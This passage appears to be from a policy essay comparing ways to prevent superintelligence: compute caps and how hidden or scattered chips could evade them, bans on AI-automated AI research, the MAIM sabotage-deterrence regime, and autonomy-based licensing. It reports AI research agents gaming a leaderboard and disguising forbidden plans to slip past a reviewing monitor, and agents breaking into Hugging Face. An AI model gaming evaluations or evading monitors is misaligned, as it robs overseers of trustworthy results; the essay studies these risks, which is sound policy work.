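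Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to someone cheating. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed, and calculate that the runs would take 7.3 days and two years. MIRI thinks inspectors might well notice a two-year run.

The limit on post-training is easier to break. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months on the first set of assumptions and in less than two and a half months on the second. Many powerful models are free to download, so a small group could train one beyond the legal limit without owning a cluster it had to declare. This may be a more practical way to cheat than training a new model from scratch.

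### Why the draft also restricts research

The five-year figure holds only if algorithms stay the same. Scher and colleagues assume the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency as Genewein and colleagues, or 27-fold over three years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to lower its cap to 10^24 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

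The same 16 chips could reach that lower cap in 67 days. To make cheating take five years again, the coalition would have to cut the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster by the same factor of 27, to about six-tenths of a single H100. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so inspectors would have to watch anybody who owned a handful of good home computers. The drafters doubt this is possible and say it would be wrong even if it were.

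They therefore restrict research that makes training cheaper. Article VIII covers methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need, methods for training across scattered, unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The coalition would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes such monitoring more feasible than it sounds. The rules would still severely restrict science, and some of the banned work would probably have helped alignment too.

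How quickly the cap would have to fall is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites efficiency gains of two to six times a year. After three years, a cap that held ability constant would be 1.25 × 10^23 at the low end of that range and below 5 × 10^21 at the high end. In the latter case, the coalition would have to prohibit runs that the draft doesn't monitor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives gains of four to eight times a year from Meta's LLaMA models, with wide margins of error.

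*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think that small training runs benefit less from better algorithms. The usual estimate is that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, but for models trained with around 10^16 FLOP the gain may have been only twentyfold. This is only slightly encouraging for a low cap such as 10^24 FLOP, which is still a hundred million times larger than 10^16. The study also found that most of the progress came from very few changes, the largest of which was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a coalition adjusts its cap only once a year, one discovery could make the cap obsolete before the next review.

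Nobody knows how far the improvement could go. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which happens to be MIRI's cap. If the estimate is roughly right, an algorithm as efficient as the brain could reach human ability in a training run right at the cap, and the brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible. The cap would not prevent this, so the research ban has to keep such an algorithm from being developed.

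### Caps a thousand times apart

MIRI describes its 10^24 threshold as a gamble that the algorithms and data available before the agreement would not be enough to build superintelligence with so little compute. Researchers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they cannot use that to predict when a model will be able to destroy humanity. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommends braking hard.

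The cap is therefore below models that MIRI considers safe. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The drafters left this margin partly because they expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. One year has now passed. If algorithms became three times as efficient in that year, a training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP can now produce roughly what DeepSeek-V3's developers got from 3 × 10^24, so the cap no longer leaves a margin below that model.

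Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would set the cap a thousand times higher. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 operations a second on running a model. Developers would have to report models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, the level at which the American bill's temporary pause begins. When he wrote, nobody had trained a model with as much computation as his cap allows.

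Aguirre thinks his limits would probably prevent a runaway superintelligence. He does not expect them to prevent AGI, which he thinks could do great harm unless the cap were quite low, and he relies on liability and licensing to deal with AGI. This is part of the reason his cap differs from MIRI's. MIRI also wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, and it uses its cap for that too.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would make up the thousandfold difference between the two limits in a little over six years. The difference matters more for what developers could do now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, so at that pace they would reach Aguirre's limit within about a year and a half. MIRI's limit would have prohibited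 training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) prohibits systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulates those above 10^21. It also bans human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence by name, so a developer who built one of them with less compute would still break the treaty. However, banning them by name brings back the question of what counts as human level. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommends the same cap and argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute.

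However, their plan would let a single multinational consortium develop models above the cap, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Another draft, by Tolga Bilge, reserves models above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and sets a further threshold at 2.5 × 10^25. In both plans, the lower threshold determines who may build a model. A pivotal act does much the same, but under these plans the countries concerned would jointly choose the builder.

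Miotti's own cap later rose, even though his treaty says that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Koopmanschap and Barten list a prohibition at 10^27 for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, and one at 10^25 for a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The most likely reason for the increase is political, because by 2025 dozens of models in everyday use had passed 10^24.

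| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Oversight begins at | What the author expects above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Dangerous AI, including AI at human level |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Runaway superintelligence; AGI may lie below |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Superintelligence at some unknown point |

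### Computing after the training is over

Developers can now improve a model's results considerably after training by letting it work longer on each question, trying several approaches and checking its answers. None of this computation adds to the training total. A company that ran an existing model for a year on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would use about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times MIRI's cap on training. The draft would allow this in a monitored data centre, as long as the work was not prohibited research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that improving models by running them for longer could weaken their plan.

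Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 operations a second, is meant for this case. It equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100s and applies to a whole system of connected models, so an owner could not avoid it just by dividing the work among many copies. But the limit is high, since a system just below it would have ten times the computing speed of the company in the example.

The two plans also differ on whether to count the computation used to train other models that contributed data. Suppose a developer uses a very large model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to generate training data for a small one, and trains the small one with 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the small model counts as 10^23 and is legal if the inspectors approve the method. The rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add the large model's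 total to the small one's, so the small model counts as slightly more than 5 × 10^26. Aguirre's method better measures where the small model's ability came from, but it is much harder to check because an inspector would need an honest history of every model that had contributed data.

### Hidden and scattered chips

A low cap is harder to enforce than a high one, because a smaller site can break it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. One image-recognition program they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

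At 40 per cent of full speed, the hidden 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's cap in 29 days, and the chips in the container would reach it in about nine and a half months. Even the 10,000 chips that a satellite could detect would take nearly eight years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. So his cap is much easier to enforce, but it would not prevent superintelligence if less computation were enough to build it.

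Besides using satellites, governments can find chips by following sales records, questioning technicians and rewarding whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million, still enough to fill many containers. MIRI admits that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

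Someone could also try to evade the limit by spreading a training run across many small sites. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Training a large model currently requires very fast links between chips, so it is slower across scattered sites. Researchers are looking for methods that need less communication, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such methods would let people train on consumer graphics cards and distributed hardware. The MIRI draft bans research on these methods for this reason, though the existing ones would still be known.

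### Models that already exist

Because the draft prevents new training but leaves existing models in use, its effect depends heavily on when it starts. An agreement today would keep far more capable models than one in August 2025 would have, along with whatever dangers they bring. Scher and colleagues foresaw this, writing that once someone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously have that ability.

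By late 2026 the judgement is out of date, or nearly so. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham describes AI that helps to build better AI, and so does the press release from Sanders and Casar. Epoch AI's tests suggest otherwise, but they cover the kind of analysis Epoch itself does. AI may be better at finding training methods that need less computing power, because a trial run soon shows whether a new method works.

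Scher and colleagues' condition requires only *substantial* automation, and a cautious drafter should assume that the best current models meet it, even though this evidence does not show that AI can replace a laboratory's researchers. A treaty written now should therefore limit use from the start.

Otherwise the permitted models could do the forbidden research. If they raised the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year, algorithms would improve by a factor of 27 in eighteen months instead of three years. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect automation to speed up progress to some degree, because better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and engineering.

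Limits on what AI models are used for are difficult to enforce. With current methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors can install slower cables that prevent training but still let finished models run. No similar hardware change would stop a model from designing a better training algorithm while letting it write accounting software, because the chips do the same kind of work in both cases. Inspectors would have to look at what the model was doing, which would expose the private business of everyone who used it. Scher and colleagues accept that such monitoring might become impossible as AI improves.

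### A first filter or a final limit

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report a more general criticism from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Newer evidence mostly supports her. Algorithms have kept improving quickly, and extra computation at the time of use now provides some of the capability that used to come only from training. Aguirre concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that a cap would not be useful for very long if the best models needed 2.5 times less compute each year, as image-recognition programs once did.

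Supporters of compute thresholds usually propose a more modest use for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such thresholds one of the best available ways to identify models that may be dangerous. Experts who responded to 98 statements in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) broadly agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes, but were divided over the role of training compute.

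A computing threshold used as a filter, to select models for examination, can tolerate more mistakes than one used as a ban. Examining a harmless model loses its developer some time and money, whereas prohibiting it by treaty means nobody ever gets to use it. MIRI's draft uses the band from 10^22 to 10^24 as a filter and the cap as a ban. MIRI defends the cap by arguing that examining a dangerous model after training would be too late. That argument is good if the model could escape or overpower its examiners, but it is a weak reason to ban the many large models that could not.

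Neither arrangement covers a dangerous model that needs little compute. A narrow system that designs viruses might take less than 10^22 FLOP to train, and its developer would then not have to report it. Somebody could also make a small model much more dangerous by connecting it to better tools, without further training.

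## Defining the banned thing as AI that improves AI

A cap on computing power weakens whenever someone finds a way to train equally capable models with less of it, and AI systems now help people find such ways. Some proposals therefore ban using AI to do the research that produces better AI, regardless of what system results. MAIM, the deterrence regime, relies on this definition more heavily than the other proposals do, and leaves rival states to enforce it by sabotage.

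### How the loop works

AI companies increasingly give research work to AI agents, which write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this AI R&D automation. Its November 2026 *Technical primer* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, when no human needs to intervene. Both partial and full automation create a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI.

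Such a loop may speed up or slow down. Suppose people take 12 months to develop a new generation of models without help from AI, and each generation then doubles the pace of research. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each generation also needs more research than the last. If each needs 1.5 times as much, the second generation takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third just under seven and the sixth just under three. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University policy research centre, records that experts at a 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go.

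If the loop does speed up, human supervision falls behind. Say examiners need three months to test a model before its developer may use it for research. That is a quarter of the time it took to develop the first generation, but longer than it takes to develop the sixth. The company must then either wait for the examiners or let untested models do its research. The models also become harder to understand. As AI does more of the work of developing each new generation, engineers who want to explain a model's behaviour have to trace more decisions that no person made.

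A ban on AI that improves AI can apply before a superintelligence exists, so violations can be identified without waiting for someone to build one. For this reason, the British draft bill makes the pursuit of automated AI research an offence in itself. But such a ban would still let human scientists build a superintelligence if they did the research themselves, whereas MIRI's treaty restricts dangerous research whoever does it. This gap is tolerable only if scientists would need many more years without AI's help.

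The ban also has to say what counts as self-improvement. A model that thinks for longer may give a better answer, but the model itself does not change. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long survey of recursive self-improvement on a Chinese business and technology site, therefore requires that the change last and that the improved system take part in the next round of improvement. Some modest experiments meet even this definition. One system revised the tools and working methods around a fixed model and raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60 to 85.6 per cent. In another, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters and scored 6.6 percentage points higher on mathematics problems it had not seen. A law against "AI that improves itself", such as the narrower bill Casar has in mind for the next Congress, might ban both experiments, while a law against fully automated AI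 research would allow them.

### A bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the second kind of definition. Their "intelligence recursion" is fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

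A recursion can turn a short lead into a long one. If a country is six months behind when its rival starts to move ten times as fast, the rival will make as much progress in the next six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any state would pull so far ahead, since China had stayed only about six months behind the United States. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that the gap in capability is what threatens a state, and that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once progress accelerates. He said this is why attempting a recursion counts as a "bid for dominance" when other AI development might not.

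Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would see a threat to its survival whether or not the state using AI to improve AI kept control of it. If that state did keep control, it could use the AI to develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles, and then dictate terms. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that Russia would not be reassured by a promise from the United States that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

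Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters a bid for dominance even if the AI would be perfectly controlled, so "uncontrolled" in this regime largely means controlled by the wrong party.

By the same reasoning, rivals would leave some uncontrolled projects alone. If Washington and Beijing ran a recursion together and shared the results, neither would gain an advantage over the other, so each would have less reason to interfere, though they could still lose control of what they built. The defender of MAIM also remarks that stealing a rival's model is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap between them. But if nobody can control the stolen model, the theft leaves two governments with it instead of one. A country that cannot carry out sabotage can do nothing about either project.

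### The ladder and the trigger

The sabotage would come in steps:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's AI projects to learn what it is building and where.
2. Insiders tamper with the training data or the model, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power plants or the cooling systems of data centres.
4. Missiles or other conventional weapons destroy the data centres.
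5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, which could lead to a general war.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the lower steps will usually be enough. They also want governments to make the steps known in advance, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals panic. Inspections would eventually supplement spying.

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines only loosely what would lead a state to attack a rival's AI project. It refers to "destabilizing AI projects" and separates these from acceptable uses, such as a data centre that only runs services for consumers. Hendrycks later gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. An appendix to the paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack among the critical capabilities. No court or inspector decides whether a project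 has crossed the line, so in practice a state attacks when it believes that a rival's project threatens its survival.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the AI running inside is serving customers or designing its successors. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would mostly watch chips, computing power and buildings, while decisive progress might come from a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took far less money and equipment to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

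American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for recursive self-improvement and prompt an attack. Or they might miss a new design until it was too late. A government that fears missing such a design has a reason to strike early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike even earlier.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the remedy is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the state is supposed to threaten sabotage when it detects a recursion, and it may be unable to detect one without inspections. It could instead threaten ordinary data centres or other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI thinks the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

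Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also point out that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so a capable state can learn a lot about what happens inside them, and that such a state needs no special excuse to spy.

The first reply is only half right. Governments would have no clearer view of rival projects without MAIM, but a doctrine of attacking on suspicion makes each misreading more dangerous. The point about lax security is stronger. An automated laboratory would probably leave traces in its internal messages and chip allocation, which spies could find even if satellites could not. But security may not stay lax, and relying on that conflicts with the paper's plan to keep the best models away from terrorists, who benefit from lax security as much as Chinese intelligence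 does. The circularity is less serious for the mildest steps on the escalation ladder, because a state can break into a network without being sure what it will find, whereas it would want to be sure before bombing a data centre.

### A line that laboratories approach gradually

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney calls recursive self-improvement a "fuzzy and continuous" red line. The United States could add a few more chips and automate a few more tasks each month, which strategists call salami slicing, and China would never see a single step that justified an attack. A laboratory might also cross the line gradually without meaning to because, as MIRI observes, a model built to be good at programming is likely to be better at AI research too.

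MIRI also thinks the line is drawn too late. If the rival reacts only when AI systems can already run a recursion, it may have little time to stop them. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see. This is much the same as its treaty, and would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge of lateness by arguing that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also reject the charge of vagueness, because deterrence often works without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. Laws that require people to be "reasonable" also constrain behavior without an exact line. They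 admit that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect governments to clarify the line through talks or, if those fail, small acts of sabotage.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. A foreign government can easily avoid coming close to an attack on the American power grid because its everyday work doesn't require it, but an AI company moves towards a recursion whenever it gives its engineers a better coding assistant. To keep a safe distance from a vague line, the company would have to give up tools that its competitors use, and no court would tell it afterwards whether that had been necessary.

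The speed of the loop makes the difficulty worse. If AI takes over research slowly, a rival has time to act but no obvious moment at which to do so. A takeover within a few days would be obvious, but by then it would be too late to act. MAIM works best at speeds between these two. Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that this is the most likely case, but because MAIM could start a war, it has to handle the other cases too.

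### Whether sabotage would work, and what might follow

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr finds the threat hard to believe. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had warned earlier that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

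Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the balance that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other. A government can see missiles coming, know who fired them and be nearly certain that its own will get through in return, but it can't be certain of any of this with AI. Sabotage might also provoke a much larger response than the saboteur expected, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking such a response.

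Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this compares MAIM with the wrong kind of deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they disable a project before it succeeds, so they don't need weapons that survive a first strike or a victim who knows who was responsible. This answers several items on Wildeford and Delaney's list. But the idea that the victim need not know who was responsible is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. If the rival's engineers think a failed training run was an accident, or blame the wrong country, they receive no such warning.

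MIRI instead objects that sabotage only delays AI projects. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly. A delay may not deter anyone if the prize is lasting world dominance.

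The reply is that delay is useful. MAIM is meant to hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. A government determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose less risky methods than a recursion. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest regime, but a state that expects sabotage may move its chips underground or scatter them, and its rivals would then know less about its research than before.

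Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost wholly disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by six months, and a further 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, so the plan would probably fail even though each step is more likely than not. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them, since 80 per cent for each step would give 51 per cent.

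RAND's researchers propose strategies without the ban. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level, and make their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress. Mazarr is not very worried about AI that improves AI because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute dominance. His plan also calls for governments to hide and disperse their AI infrastructure, which would make MAIM nearly impossible to operate, so a country could not sensibly follow both plans.

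### What share of research makes a loop

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work the definition describes. According to Huxiu, AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code. But only 11.9 per cent of the proposed changes to that code involve little human interaction, so engineers still direct or check most of what the AI writes. Besides writing code, research includes choosing what to try and deciding what a result means. AISI finds that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

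METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the effect at Anthropic in a report of November 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

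In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), the writer Linch argues that doubled progress understates how much faster the research itself has become. AI can speed up research, but it does not by itself give a company more chips or data, and the easy ideas run out. Linch concludes that we are already in the early or middle stages of recursive self-improvement. The arithmetic is plausible. If progress rose with the square root of research effort, for example, doubling progress would take four times as much research. But the conclusion uses a looser definition than AISI's, because it includes a process that people are still in charge of.

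A test of unaided research had a much less dramatic result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. One technique is a small sample, but the result is compatible with METR's, because an assistant that cannot run a project alone can still help the people who run it work much faster.

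Where the line falls matters because the speed of research depends on how much of it AI does. If AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These are upper limits, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Still, if AI did 90 per cent of the research, it could go ten times as fast, the pace at which Hendrycks and colleagues expect a decade of research to take a year. People would still be doing a tenth of the work, so it would not be "fully autonomous" and would not strictly be a recursion. A rival that waited for full autonomy before acting could be overtaken before anyone reached it. Setting the threshold at half would avoid this, but it could mean sabotaging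 companies for work they may already be doing, and there is no agreed way to measure AI's share.

Under the strict definition, no laboratory was running an intelligence recursion in November 2026. The American bill's definition requires only that a system can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's models can do so.

### Automated safety research

AI can also do research that makes AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models of about two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery of the user and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one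 chip, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard before trying again.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

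Taken literally, a ban on automated AI research would forbid this work. People chose the faults and the tests, but the agents chose the methods, and another copy of Claude approved the code before each run. Under the British draft, the offence depends on whether a person approved the methods, so the developers could well be committing one. MAIM would be more lenient, because correcting small models gives no state a lead over another.

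An exemption for safety research would need further rules, because the agents work to raise a test score and don't need to understand safety. If their employer replaced the test for deception with a test of programming or chip design, much the same software would be doing research into more capable AI. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but had no reason to reject one that made it better. A regulator who allowed only safety research would have to reject methods that improved these abilities, and approve the list of tests in advance.

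A monitor also caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance raised its score. In some of the others, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study also covers only faults that a test can measure. In research where people cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, an agent's errors could pass unnoticed into the next model.

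Another experiment is harder to classify under a ban. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This was a step in the loop, because an AI helped make its more capable successor, but it also made that successor safer. An exemption limited to small models would not cover this work, although it is most needed for the most capable models.

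Inspectors inside the laboratory could read the tests and check that the model had become more honest without becoming more capable. A foreign intelligence agency with partial access might learn only that Anthropic's AI was training Anthropic's next AI. Under MAIM, it would have to decide whether to attack on that evidence, so an exemption for safety research would do little without the inspections that the regime is meant to secure later.

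## Defining the banned thing by autonomy and generality

A ban on automated AI research stops AI from doing one job by itself. Anthony Aguirre, who also wants limits on computing power, extends this idea to all tasks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he interprets AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers systems that are strong in all three the most dangerous. He argues that people can manage a highly capable system as long as it stays within one field or does not act on its own.

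### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complicated actions with real consequences, without much human oversight. Share-trading programs and self-driving cars qualify. A strongly general system handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones, as GPT-4 could. Strong intelligence means matching human experts, at its best tasks if the system is narrow and across a broad range of tasks if it is general. AlphaFold counts as strongly intelligent even though it only predicts the shapes of proteins.

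People keep an advantage over any system that lacks one of these three properties. They can outwit a system that lacks intelligence. A misbehaving trading program lacks generality, so it can only trade and can't talk an engineer out of unplugging it. A system that lacks autonomy needs people to carry out its advice, however brilliant that advice is. When Aguirre wrote, only humans combined all three properties. He thinks a machine that combined them could replace people altogether, whereas most software only assists them.

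Aguirre would rely on liability rather than simply outlawing the combination. Anyone who built or ran such a system would face strict liability, the rule that courts apply to explosives and wild animals, and would have to pay for any harm it caused even if nobody could prove they were at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could halt dangerous work. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build "full AGI" until they could make it controllable. By "full AGI" he means a system that matches the top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, a higher standard than AGI usually implies and close to some definitions of superintelligence.

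### Two properties without the third

A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked just one of the properties, so the rule works only if systems lacking any one of them are safe enough.

An autonomous and general system without much intelligence might be a personal assistant that books trips, answers letters and fills in forms, but makes mistakes an expert would not. One such assistant would not threaten a state, but a great many might. Aguirre's figures imply that his cap on running speed would allow a single connected system to contain 10,000 to 100,000 copies of a model, each processing text as fast as a person. That many copies could do a lot of damage if they were used for fraud, even if each was only mediocre at it.

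A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but not general, and Aguirre would leave it to existing vehicle rules. But a program that did nothing except break into computers would fit the same description. Aguirre recognises that narrow systems can be dangerous in biology, where he suggests stricter treatment for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and only answers questions. Regulators would therefore need a list of especially dangerous subjects as well as the three properties of autonomy, skill and generality.

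An intelligent and general system without autonomy would give expert advice on medicine, law and engineering but leave every action to its user. Aguirre wants companies to build such systems and thinks that they and other AI tools could provide almost everything people hope to get from AGI, though more slowly. The remaining danger comes from the user. Today, someone who wants a chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to commit a crime, and a knowledgeable, obedient adviser would remove that obstacle.

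For these reasons, Aguirre would add a licensing system. The developer of a system strong in two of the three properties would have to register its training with a national authority and pass independent safety audits before release. A developer would need approval before training a system strong in all three, and the system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably count as strongly autonomous and general. Epoch AI's tests cast doubt on whether such agents match experts across a broad range of tasks, but a cautious regulator could already require approval for training them.

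### Red lines for behaviour

A rule can also list things that no system may do, whatever its other properties. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls these behavioural red lines, and gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computers as examples. The influential *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and other countries, drew it up in Beijing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, gives examples that only partly overlap with those five.

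| Subject | Beijing, 2024: no AI system should | Global Call: examples of what to prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Power | Take actions to increase its power unduly | None |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help develop such weapons |
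| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
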